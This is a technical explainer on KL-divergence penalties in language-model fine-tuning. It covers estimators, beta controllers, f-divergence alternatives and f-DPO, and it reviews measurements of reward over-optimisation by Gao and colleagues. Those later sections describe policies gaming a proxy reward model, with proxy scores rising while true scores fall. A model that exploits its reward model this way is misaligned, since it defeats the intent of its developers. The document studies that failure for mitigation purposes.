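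Both stable configurations produced usable models, but k1 in the reward gave better ones than k3 in the loss. The researchers tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, averaging 32 answers per question over three training seeds. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the relative advantage of k1 in the reward averaged 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on science. For Llama, it was 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on science. Raising β lowered scores in both configurations.

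These runs compare the configurations at equal β, which need not mean equal KL divergence, and the two also treat later tokens differently, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the difference between forward and reverse KL. Another test does support the importance of the gradient. With Qwen at β = 0.1, Shah and colleagues added k3 to both the reward and the loss, which corrects its gradient, and this scored higher than adding k3 to the loss alone. They also measured entropy and forward KL during training, but neither explained the difference in scores.

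Tang and Munos found almost no difference between the correct gradient and k3 in the loss in a similar setting. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same MATH problems with a weak penalty and plotted reward against KL divergence. The two methods produced similar curves, while k1 in the loss reached the same reward only at a higher KL divergence. They suggest that forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when the policy stays close to the reference.

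In their second experiment, the policy started far from the reference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the reverse KL between them, with no other reward. Using k3 in the loss reduced the KL only slightly. The correct token-level gradient reduced it more, and the full gradient for whole responses reduced it faster still. The choice of estimator therefore matters more as the policy moves further from the reference, as it can in long training runs.

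Liu and colleagues ran the missing test of k2, training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 7,300 problems at β = 0.5. Using k1 in the loss gave nearly the same results as using no penalty. k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did, with less variation in reward and slightly higher entropy. Both k2 and k3 kept the training reward below that of the unpenalised run, as expected with a strong penalty.

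### Choosing and adjusting β

The simplest approach is to fix β and compare several values. The useful range depends on the reward's scale and the task. The experiments above used values from 0.001 to 1. With a fixed β, the final KL divergence can vary with the random seed.

When Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a chosen KL instead, they adjusted β with a feedback controller:

e_t = clip((KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

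β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t)

β rises when the measured KL is above the target, which pulls the policy back, and falls when the KL is below it. Clipping limits each change in β to 2%, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. In the three-response example, a target of 1.20 nats would bring β to 0.5 if training reached the optimum for each value of β. Like a KL budget, the controller compensates for a change in the reward's scale.

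An adaptive controller can adjust β too late. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO ran with an adaptive controller that started at β = 0.05, and the reward began to fall partway through training because the policy had moved so far from the reference policy that the KL term dominated the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward from the same reward model, but with a much larger KL divergence.

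*Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, uses a more elaborate controller. It responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, and aims to keep the KL per token between 0.10 and 0.20 nats. According to the paper, this settles faster and overshoots less than a controller that uses only the current error. However, no controller corrects a poorly chosen target. In the example, a target of 6.55 nats would lead to the β = 0.25 policy, which almost always answers C.

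### Resetting the reference policy

Developers can change the reference instead of β. They train for a while, replace the reference with a copy of the current policy, and continue training. The measured KL divergence drops to zero at each reset, so the policy can move away from the new reference under the same β.

If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies the latest reference probabilities by exp(r/β) and normalises. After m rounds the policy is

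π_m(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(m · r(x, y)/β)

which is the policy that a single round would give with β/m. In the example, two rounds at β = 1 lead to the β = 0.5 policy, and four lead to the β = 0.25 policy. The KL measured during training would hide much of this movement: at the end of the second round it would be 0.42 nats from the latest reference but 1.20 from the original one. Resets still slow the policy down, but they remove the limit on how far it can eventually go.

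That is less of a concern when the reward is reliable. Liu and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 method for long reinforcement learning runs on reasoning tasks, which periodically resets its reference policy and uses the k2 estimator in the loss. They say the resets recover the performance lost by keeping the reference fixed, while the penalty still helps prevent overfitting and keep long runs stable.

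### Who keeps the penalty and who drops it

The KL penalty remains the usual choice for training on learned reward models. Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL distance to a reference policy. He adds that many other regularisers have appeared in research but were not used in the next model in the same line.

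Not all methods use an explicit KL penalty. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) instead change the learned reward to allow for its possible errors. They argue that a penalty only restricts how far the policy optimises a flawed proxy. They still measure KL to gauge how far the policy has drifted and how much error to allow for.

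RLVR recipes differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1 followed GRPO in using k3 in the loss. DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, dropped the penalty, as did the more recent recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. According to Shah and colleagues, DAPO did so to let the model explore further from its starting point and to save memory, since training without a penalty needs no reference model. They also report that Prime-RL, a library for asynchronous training, appears to have removed its KL loss. In 2025, Vassoyan and colleagues proposed a compromise that lifts the penalty only on critical tokens, also to encourage exploration.

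The experiments in "A Comedy of Estimators" provide some evidence both for and against using the penalty. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on fresh samples to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the run without a penalty did best. They then trained the same model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using an asynchronous system in which an older copy of the policy generates the responses. The unpenalised runs were unstable, while k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept training stable at a β of only 0.005. So even when a reliable checker removes one reason for the penalty, training on old samples can be a reason to keep it.

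He, Qu and colleagues, in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, distinguish the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the supervised model, from PPO's clipping, which keeps each update near the current policy. Without the KL penalty, clipping still limits the size of each step but not the total distance, so many small steps can take the policy arbitrarily far from where it started.

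## Other penalties and the conditions they must meet

Reverse KL is one of many ways to measure how far a policy has moved from the reference policy. Most of the alternatives that researchers have tried in RLHF belong to a family called f-divergences. Each one averages a function f of the probability ratio u over responses drawn from the reference policy:

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π_ref}[f(u(y))]

The function must be convex, and f(1) must be 0. These two properties make the divergence zero when the policies are identical and, since u averages 1 under the reference policy, never negative. Setting f(u) = u log u gives reverse KL, because weighting by u turns an average over the reference policy into an average over the policy. Setting f(u) = −log u gives forward KL.

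Adding a multiple of u − 1 to f does not change the divergence, because u − 1 has mean zero under the reference policy. The k3 estimator similarly adds a term with mean zero. An f-divergence also depends only on probability ratios, so two responses that differ by a comma count as no more alike than two unrelated ones. Penalties that take similarity into account, such as Wasserstein distances, are not f-divergences.

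### The optimum for a general f

Suppose that training maximises E_π[r] − β · D_f(π ‖ π_ref) for one prompt. The derivation follows the one for reverse KL. Adding probability to response y raises the penalty by β f′(u(y)) per unit, where f′ is the derivative of f, so β f′(u) is the price of more probability on that response. At the maximum, reward minus price has the same value, λ, for every response that the policy still gives. Then f′(u) = (r − λ)/β, and

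π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · (f′)⁻¹((r(x, y) − λ)/β)

Here (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of f′, and λ is the value that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Raising λ lowers every probability, so bisection can find this value.

For reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1, and its inverse is exp(s − 1). *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) works through this case for β = 1. For general β, λ = β(log Z − 1), and substituting this value gives the exponential tilt again. Most other penalties have no such formula for λ.

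Dividing by a constant instead of subtracting λ works for reverse KL, because subtracting inside an exponential is the same as dividing outside it, but other functions don't have this property. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, first write the general optimum as π_ref · (f′)⁻¹(r/β) divided by a constant Z, although their proof uses the subtracted λ. For forward KL, the divided formula would require dividing by Response A's reward, which is 0. It would also make the policy depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. With the correct formula, which subtracts λ, adding a constant to every reward raises λ by the same constant and leaves the policy unchanged, as Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*.

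### Uniqueness, a formula, and a formula that DPO can invert

There are three separate requirements for a penalty: the objective has only one optimum, there is a formula for that optimum, and the formula can be inverted to recover the reward from the policy. Papers on these penalties often state only a single condition on f.

The objective has only one optimal policy if f is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches. If two different policies tied for the best value, an equal mixture of them would have the average of their rewards but less than the average of their penalties, so it would score higher than both.

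Total variation, half the average of the absolute value of u − 1, fails this test. The penalty is β for each unit of probability moved, wherever it goes. In the three-response example, moving probability from A to C raises the expected reward by 3 per unit, so for β above 3 the optimal policy is the reference policy. For β between 2 and 3, the optimal policy moves all of A's probability to C and leaves B's unchanged. For β below 2, it always answers C. At exactly β = 3, every split of A's probability between A and C is equally good.

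Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, prove that the formula above gives the unique optimum for any strictly convex f with a continuous derivative, with one addition. For penalties whose f′ tends to a finite limit as u goes to zero, a response gets a probability of exactly zero if its (r − λ)/β is at or below that limit.

The chi-squared divergence can give a response zero probability. Its derivative is u − 1, so the optimal ratio is 1 + (r − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. In the example, all three responses keep some probability until β falls to about 0.10. At β = 0.1, λ is 0.12 and the formula for A gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the policy drops A and answers B 97% of the time and C 3%.

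**An invertible formula.** DPO needs the reward written in terms of the policy. For a response with positive probability, the reward is always r = β f′(u) + λ, and λ cancels just as β log Z does for reverse KL. For a response with zero probability, the policy determines only an upper limit on the reward. In the chi-squared example at β = 0.1, the optimal policy would be the same whether A's proxy reward were 0 or −500.

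Wang and colleagues therefore require f′ to be invertible and undefined at zero. In practice this means that f′ falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero. Their proof adds a multiplier for the constraint that no probability may be negative, and this multiplier can be non-zero only for a response whose probability is zero. If f′ is undefined at zero, no response has zero probability at the optimum, so the multiplier is zero for every response and the simple expression for the reward remains.

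Wu and colleagues give this condition for the optimum to have a closed form. Latham and Moharrami show that the closed form holds under a weaker condition, and that only the inversion depends on the behaviour at zero. Exact zeros still complicate their analysis. They study a problem with two rewards, one of which must stay above a minimum, and control the balance with a weight on the second reward. When the optimal policy contains zeros, changing this weight over some range may not change the second reward.

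Adding reverse KL to the chi-squared divergence restores the inversion, because log u goes to minus infinity as u approaches zero. The chi-squared part still dominates when u is large, and it provides the mixture's guarantees against over-optimisation.

### What the two ends of f′ control

| Penalty | f(u) | f′(u) | f′ as u → 0 | f′ as u → ∞ | Unique optimum | DPO-style inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
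| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | −∞ | ∞, like log u | Yes | Yes |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | −∞ | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | −∞ | log 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Chi-squared | ½(u − 1)² | u − 1 | −1 | ∞, like u | Yes | No |
| Mixed chi-squared plus KL | ½(u − 1)² + u log u | u + log u | −∞ | ∞, like u | Yes | Yes |
| Total variation | ½ abs(u − 1) | −½ if u < 1, ½ if u > 1 | −½ | ½ | No | No |

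(The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each policy with the average of the two. The f in the table gives twice its usual value. Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues define chi-squared without the factor of ½, which doubles it.)

The behaviour of f′ near zero determines how strongly the penalty discourages making the reference policy's responses much less likely. Cutting a response's probability to a tenth of its reference value lowers f′ by 9 under forward KL, 2.3 under reverse KL, 1.7 under Jensen-Shannon and 0.9 under chi-squared. A larger fall in f′ means that a larger reward gap is needed to justify the cut.

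How f′ behaves at large u determines how strongly the penalty discourages amplifying rare responses. Response C has a reference probability of 0.001, so its ratio u can reach 1,000. Between u = 1 and u = 1,000, f′ rises by 999 under chi-squared and 6.9 under reverse KL, but only by 1 under forward KL and 0.69 under Jensen-Shannon. When f′ has a finite limit as u grows, the marginal penalty for giving a response more probability is bounded, however rare the response is under the reference policy.

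How strict a penalty is about dropping common responses is independent of how strict it is about amplifying rare ones. Forward KL is strict about the first and lenient about the second. Chi-squared is the reverse, and Jensen-Shannon is fairly lenient about both.

### The example under forward KL

For forward KL the inverse of f′ is −1/s, so the optimal probability ratio is

u(y) = β/(λ − r(y))

and λ must be larger than the highest reward. At β = 0.25 the probabilities sum to 1 when λ is 3.00027. A's ratio is then 0.25/3.00027, or 0.083, and B's is 0.125. C's is 913, because its reward is so close to λ.

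| Penalty at β = 0.25 | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.963 | 2.92 | −0.93 |
| Forward KL | 0.075 | 0.012 | 0.913 | 2.75 | −0.90 |

Forward KL keeps 14 times as much probability on A as reverse KL, but the policy still gives C 91% of the time and gives the good response B less often than under reverse KL. Under forward KL, a response's ratio falls in inverse proportion to the distance between its reward and λ, whereas under reverse KL it falls exponentially with the reward gap. At β = 0.1, the policy would still give A 3% of the time under forward KL, but less than once in ten billion responses under reverse KL.

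Forward KL's leniency toward rare responses is easier to see if C is rarer. If the reference policy produced C once in a billion responses, the optimal policy under reverse KL at β = 0.25 would produce it about 0.003% of the time, but the optimal policy under forward KL would still produce it about 91% of the time. The forward KL formula allows A and B only about 9% between them, and C gets the rest, regardless of its reference probability. A real training run might never sample C and so never find this optimum, but the penalty itself would not prevent the policy from reaching it.

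Jensen-Shannon does worse than either at this β. It caps the penalty for rare responses but behaves like reverse KL at the lower end, and its optimal policy answers C more than 99.99% of the time.

### Equal β is not equal strength

These comparisons hold β fixed, which is a poor way to decide which penalty is better. Even for small moves, β means different things. Near the reference policy, the optimal ratio is approximately

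u(y) ≈ 1 + (r(y) − r̄)/(β f″(1))

where r̄ is the average reward under the reference policy and f″(1) is the curvature of f at 1. This curvature is 1 for reverse KL, forward KL and chi-squared, but ½ for the Jensen-Shannon function in the table and 2 for the mixed penalty. If chi-squared is defined without the ½, the curvature of the mixture is 3. Rescaling β by the curvature makes the penalties agree for small moves. For large moves no rescaling can do so, because the functions have different shapes.

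A fairer comparison sets β separately for each penalty so that all reach the same average proxy reward. Reverse KL reaches 0.95 at β = 0.5, and forward KL needs a β of about 2.05 to match it. The resulting policy gives 61% A, 10% B and 28% C, and its true reward is −0.18, compared with 0.16 for reverse KL.

Another way to compare the penalties is to tune β separately for each. The true reward under forward KL then peaks at about 0.13, near β = 3.4, well below the peak of 0.25 under reverse KL. This ranking is specific to an example in which the reward model's error is on a rare response. If the reward model instead scored common, good responses too low, forward KL's strong penalty for dropping them would be an advantage.

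### Penalties as protection against reward errors

The choice of penalty can also be read as a choice of which reward errors to guard against. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, picture an opponent who sees the policy and then changes the rewards to hurt it. Write Δ(y) for the amount by which the opponent lowers the reward of response y, with a negative Δ for an increase. For any policy π,

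E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = min_Δ E_π[r − Δ], over all Δ with E_{π_ref}[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1

The penalised value of a policy is therefore its average reward in the worst case that the constraint allows. (Brekelmans and colleagues call this penalty "forward" KL, and their β is the inverse of the one used here.)

The proof is short. For an allowed Δ, let S be the average of exp(Δ/β) under the reference policy, and let π_Δ be the reference policy multiplied by exp(Δ/β) and divided by S. Then

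β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[Δ] = β · KL(π ‖ π_Δ) − β log S

Since S is at most 1, the right-hand side can't be negative, so no allowed change lowers the policy's reward by more than its penalty. The change Δ = β log u lowers the reward by exactly that much, and S is then 1.

At the β = 0.5 optimum, this worst case raises A's reward by 0.355 and lowers B's by 0.645 and C's by 2.645. All three responses then have a reward of 0.355, which is also the maximum of the objective. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that game theory predicts equal rewards at an equilibrium, because a player who mixes several actions must be indifferent between them.

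The constraint limits the protection in two ways. First, C is rare and contributes 0.001 · exp(Δ/β) to the average, so the opponent can lower its reward by at most β log 1000. At β = 0.5 this is 3.45, which is less than the reward model's actual error of 4 on C. Second, the constraint rules out any change that lowers the reference policy's average reward, so it assumes that the reward model doesn't overrate the reference policy on average.

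If the reward model's error breaks the constraint, a weaker guarantee still holds. The policy's true reward is at least its penalised value minus β log E_{π_ref}[exp(Δ/β)], where Δ is now the reward model's actual error. In the example, the guaranteed true reward is 0.12 at β = 1 (the actual value is 0.21), −0.34 at β = 0.5 (actual 0.16) and −0.99 at β = 0.25 (actual −0.93). Developers can't compute the guarantee without knowing the error, but the example shows how quickly it weakens as β falls.

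Husain and colleagues had already proved a version of this idea for any convex penalty in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021), and Brekelmans and colleagues worked out the worst case for a family of divergences that includes both directions of KL. Each penalty defines its own set of allowed changes to the reward. At β = 0.25, the worst case for reverse KL's optimal policy lowers C's reward by 1.72 and raises A's by 1.28. For forward KL's optimal policy, it lowers C's reward by only 0.86 and raises A's by 2.14. Forward KL mainly protects against a reward that is too low for the common response, which matches its behaviour in the example.

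In a test with two actions worth 1.1 and 0.8, Brekelmans and colleagues also tried a divergence that grows faster than chi-squared. With a weak penalty, the optimal policy gave the worse action zero probability. Indifference failed because that action was still worth less than the other after the opponent's changes.

One can also derive a penalty from the reward errors it should guard against. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman et al., 2021) shows that guarding against a given set of reward errors is the same as subtracting a penalty equal to the largest average loss that any error in the set can cause the policy. In principle, developers who knew what kinds of mistakes their reward model made could derive a suitable penalty this way, but in practice they have usually picked a standard divergence and tested it.

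### f-DPO

Wang and colleagues made the first broad comparison of this kind for preference training. Earlier work by Go and colleagues had used f-divergences to fit a language model to a target distribution, but as Wang and colleagues note, the user had to specify that target and estimate its normalising constant. Their own method, f-DPO, needs neither. It replaces the log ratio in the DPO loss with f′, and minimises the average of

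−log σ(β f′(u(preferred)) − β f′(u(rejected)))

For forward KL, a response's score is −β/u. In the example at β = 0.25, the scores at the optimum are about −3, −2 and 0, which equal the proxy rewards (0, 1 and 3) minus λ. For Jensen-Shannon, the score is β log(2u/(1 + u)). Both scores have a ceiling. Under forward KL, every response starts at −β and none can rise above 0, so raising the preferred response's probability can add at most β to its margin over the rejected response. Any further widening must come from lowering the rejected response's probability.

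They also tested α-divergences, whose derivative is (1 − u^(−α))/α. As α increases from 0 to 1, the divergence changes from reverse KL to forward KL, and the upper bound on the score falls from infinity to β.

The first test of f-DPO repeated the film-review task from the original DPO paper. f-DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at a given divergence, as DPO had in that paper. Reverse KL gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest, with Jensen-Shannon between them.

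PPO had particular difficulty with the other penalties. Its samples come from the policy, so to estimate an f-divergence it has to divide f(u) by u, where u is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference probability. When u is 0.01, the resulting penalty is −4.6 for reverse KL, about 64 for Jensen-Shannon and 461 for forward KL. PPO trains a second network to predict future reward, and such large swings made the predictions unreliable. Moving the penalty from the reward to the loss helped. Because its penalty varies less, reverse KL has a practical advantage in reinforcement learning that is unrelated to the quality of its optimum.

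The main comparison used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each test prompt at a temperature of 1.

| Penalty | Alignment accuracy (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
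| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Self-BLEU measures how much the responses overlap in wording, and the last column is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct. Accuracy in DPO training is normally the share of comparisons in which the model's implied reward is higher for the response people preferred. Guessing would score 50%, so the forward-KL model had learned very little about the preferences.

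Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of divergence lets developers trade accuracy for diversity. Their results are consistent with this, but they report only one result per penalty rather than a curve over several values of β. Reverse KL with a larger β might therefore offer the same trade, since it would also keep the policy closer to its diverse starting point. Accuracy is lower at α = 0.3 than at the values tested on either side, which suggests that differences of a couple of points may be noise.

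Sampling temperature also affected diversity far more than the choice of penalty did. For the reverse-KL model, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 increased the share of distinct two-word sequences from 0.151 to 0.657, though the paper does not report whether the text was still good. Switching to forward KL at temperature 1 increased the share only to 0.210.

Jensen-Shannon looks like the best compromise in the table, with nearly the accuracy of reverse KL and slightly more diversity. It also did better than reverse KL when GPT-4 compared answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Neither result is much evidence of how strong current systems are. In one comparison that the Jensen-Shannon model won, its answer correctly described how cells make proteins, then repeated the same sentence about ribosomes until it was cut off. GPT-4 preferred it because the PPO model's answer was less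 accurate.

Wang and colleagues also studied calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. They prove that training can raise the expected calibration error by at most 2√(2K), where K is the KL divergence between the trained and the original model. The error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when K is below 0.125 nats, much less than most divergences in the example. In their experiments, calibration got worse during training, and a larger β slowed the decline.

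### Later work on general f

Wu and colleagues supply theory that f-DPO lacked. They study online RLHF, in which the policy's own responses go to labellers during training, and prove that the total shortfall from the optimum grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This holds for every f that meets the invertibility condition. The penalties differ in a constant that multiplies the bound, which is the largest value of

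1/(u f″(u))

This measures how sensitive log u is to the reward when λ is held fixed. It is 1 for reverse KL at every u and below 1 for the mixed chi-squared penalty. For forward KL it equals u, so it is 913 for Response C at β = 0.25. A small error in the score of a heavily amplified response can therefore have a very large effect under forward KL.

In simulations with ten possible actions and a linear reward, the mixed penalty came closer to its optimum than reverse KL did, but Wu and colleagues measured each penalty against the optimum of its own objective. Their mixed penalty is also three times as strong as reverse KL at the same β for small moves away from the reference policy, and a policy that moves less is easier to get right. The simulations show how quickly the algorithms learn, not whether the learned policies have a high true reward.

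Some recent methods with an f in their name use an f-divergence for something other than the penalty. In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) divide the sampled responses to each prompt into those with above-average and below-average rewards, and train the model to increase an f-divergence between the two groups. They report better results than GRPO on mathematics. The reference policy still enters through β log u, as it does in ordinary DPO, so their comparison of divergences doesn't test alternatives to the KL penalty.

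## Reward over-optimisation as measured

Measuring over-optimisation requires a true reward to compare with the proxy. For a real model, the true reward is human judgement, and tracking it through a whole training run would take a huge number of human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. Most later measurements copy their design.

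### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues treated the score from the InstructGPT project's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

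On average, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. One test prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Ranked by a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores for single prompts are erratic, and the clean rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

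The gold model is an imperfect copy of human preferences, and the experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model's labels, not the gap between those labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models tend to make correlated mistakes, which could make a proxy look more reliable against a gold model than it would against people.

### The fitted curves

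Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the gold score when they plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. They set the initial policy's average score to 0, so the formulas give the gain:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are coefficients fitted to the data, with separate values for each method. This β is not the penalty weight, which was zero in nearly all of their reinforcement learning runs. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises and β how fast over-optimisation eats into the gain. Setting the derivatives to zero locates the peaks:

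| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test, because they chose it after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

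Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of α fitted every proxy size, while β fell as the proxies grew. A 20% fall in β, which raises α/β from 2 to 2.5, moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 nats to 20. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

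Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are both normally distributed, selecting on the proxy raises the gold reward by a fixed fraction of the proxy gain. That fraction is the gold reward's variance divided by the sum of the two variances, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. For it to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the responses the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were better might reward answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues expect errors of this kind to account for most of the β term, though they did not isolate them.

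The formula also suggests how much developers might gain by retraining the reward model as the policy changes. If they split a run into k rounds with a new reward model for each, and each round covers a distance of d/k with the same coefficients, the total gain is

k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The last term, βd log k, is the benefit of retraining, derived by calculation rather than experiment. The calculation assumes that distances d add up across rounds, and it must fail for large k because the formula breaks down at small distances.

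### How much KL best-of-n uses

Gao and colleagues measured KL in the reinforcement learning runs, but for best-of-n they used a standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, give every response a rank q between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference policy's responses that score below it. For one draw from the reference policy, q is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n draws ranks below q only if all n of them do, which has probability qⁿ, so the density of its rank is nqⁿ⁻¹. This density is the probability ratio u. Averaging its logarithm over the best-of-n policy gives

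KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log q] = log n − (n − 1)/n

because log q averages −1/n. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, reaches the same result by way of exponential random variables.

The derivation treats q as continuous, which requires every response to have negligible probability. OpenAI's blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* mentions this condition, but many papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses. The most best-of-n can do is always pick the better one, so the true KL never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the three-response example with n = 3, the formula gives 0.43 nats and the true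 value is 0.12.

Beirami and colleagues prove that if no response has a reference probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This error is negligible for long responses and moderate n. At n = 60,000, however, the bound is useful only if every response has a probability below about one in ten billion, and short answers such as "A sponge" are surely more likely than that. The experiment's best-of-n KL values may therefore be too high on some prompts.

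The same reasoning gives upper bounds for other divergences. According to Mroueh, the forward KL of best-of-n is at most n − 1 − log n. At n = 1,000, the bound is 5.9 nats for reverse KL and 992 nats for forward KL. The forward bound is much larger because the best-of-n policy almost never gives the responses that rank low by reward among the reference policy's responses.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

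In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues added the KL penalty and varied its weight, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score followed the same curve against KL at every weight. A heavier penalty only made the run settle at a lower KL, and stopping an unpenalised run at that KL would have given the same gold score.

The penalty raised the *proxy* score at a given KL, as the theory predicts, but did not measurably raise the gold score. The gap between the two scores was therefore wider with the penalty than without it, which is why the researchers left the penalty out of their other runs.

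On this evidence, the KL penalty limits over-optimisation by limiting how far the policy moves, but does not improve the direction in which it moves. The penalty is convenient because a penalised run converges, so developers don't have to stop it at the right step, though they still need to know which KL to aim for. To beat early stopping, a penalty would have to produce a policy with a higher true reward at the same KL.

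It is uncertain how far the finding generalises. Gao and colleagues report some evidence that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the growth of KL. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and they could not explain why. Lambert writes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook, that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance. He cites no experiment for this claim, and Gao and colleagues found no such reduction in their setting.

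### Why KL does not compare effort across methods

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to fall from it. KL counts every change in the policy's probabilities, including changes unrelated to the reward, so this difference does not show that reinforcement learning optimises less at 10 nats than best-of-n does in any sense that matters to a developer.

Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy add KL without affecting the proxy or true reward, while small, well-aimed changes can alter its behaviour a great deal. Suppose that Response A in the three-response example comes in two equally likely wordings. A policy that drops the second wording and changes nothing else has a KL of 0.9 × log 2, or 0.62 nats, but its proxy and true rewards stay the same. The β = 1 optimum has a KL of only 0.10 nats and nearly triples the proxy reward.

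The two methods also move differently. Best-of-n only reorders responses that the reference policy actually produced, and its KL grows with log n. In reinforcement learning each step starts from the policy that the last step left behind, and without a penalty KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. OpenAI's post sums this up as "not all nats are equal". In settings such as summarisation, it reports, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to get that far. (If the formula overstates the KL of best-of-n, the real difference between the methods is even larger.)

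When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores but peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n. So best-of-n is better if the aim is to use little KL, and reinforcement learning is better if the aim is the highest gold score. KL is still useful for tracking a single method, where it gave smooth curves and consistent peaks. Using KL to compare penalties is also a problem, because a policy trained with a different divergence may use its KL differently. A better curve of proxy reward against KL is therefore weak evidence about the true reward.

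### The same pattern in DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO over-optimises even though it trains no separate reward model. They used the Reddit summarisation data and Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, which use the same β log u scores in different losses. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and the rejected response, and SLiC stops increasing the margin once it is large enough. They tried seven values of β for each method and model size, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

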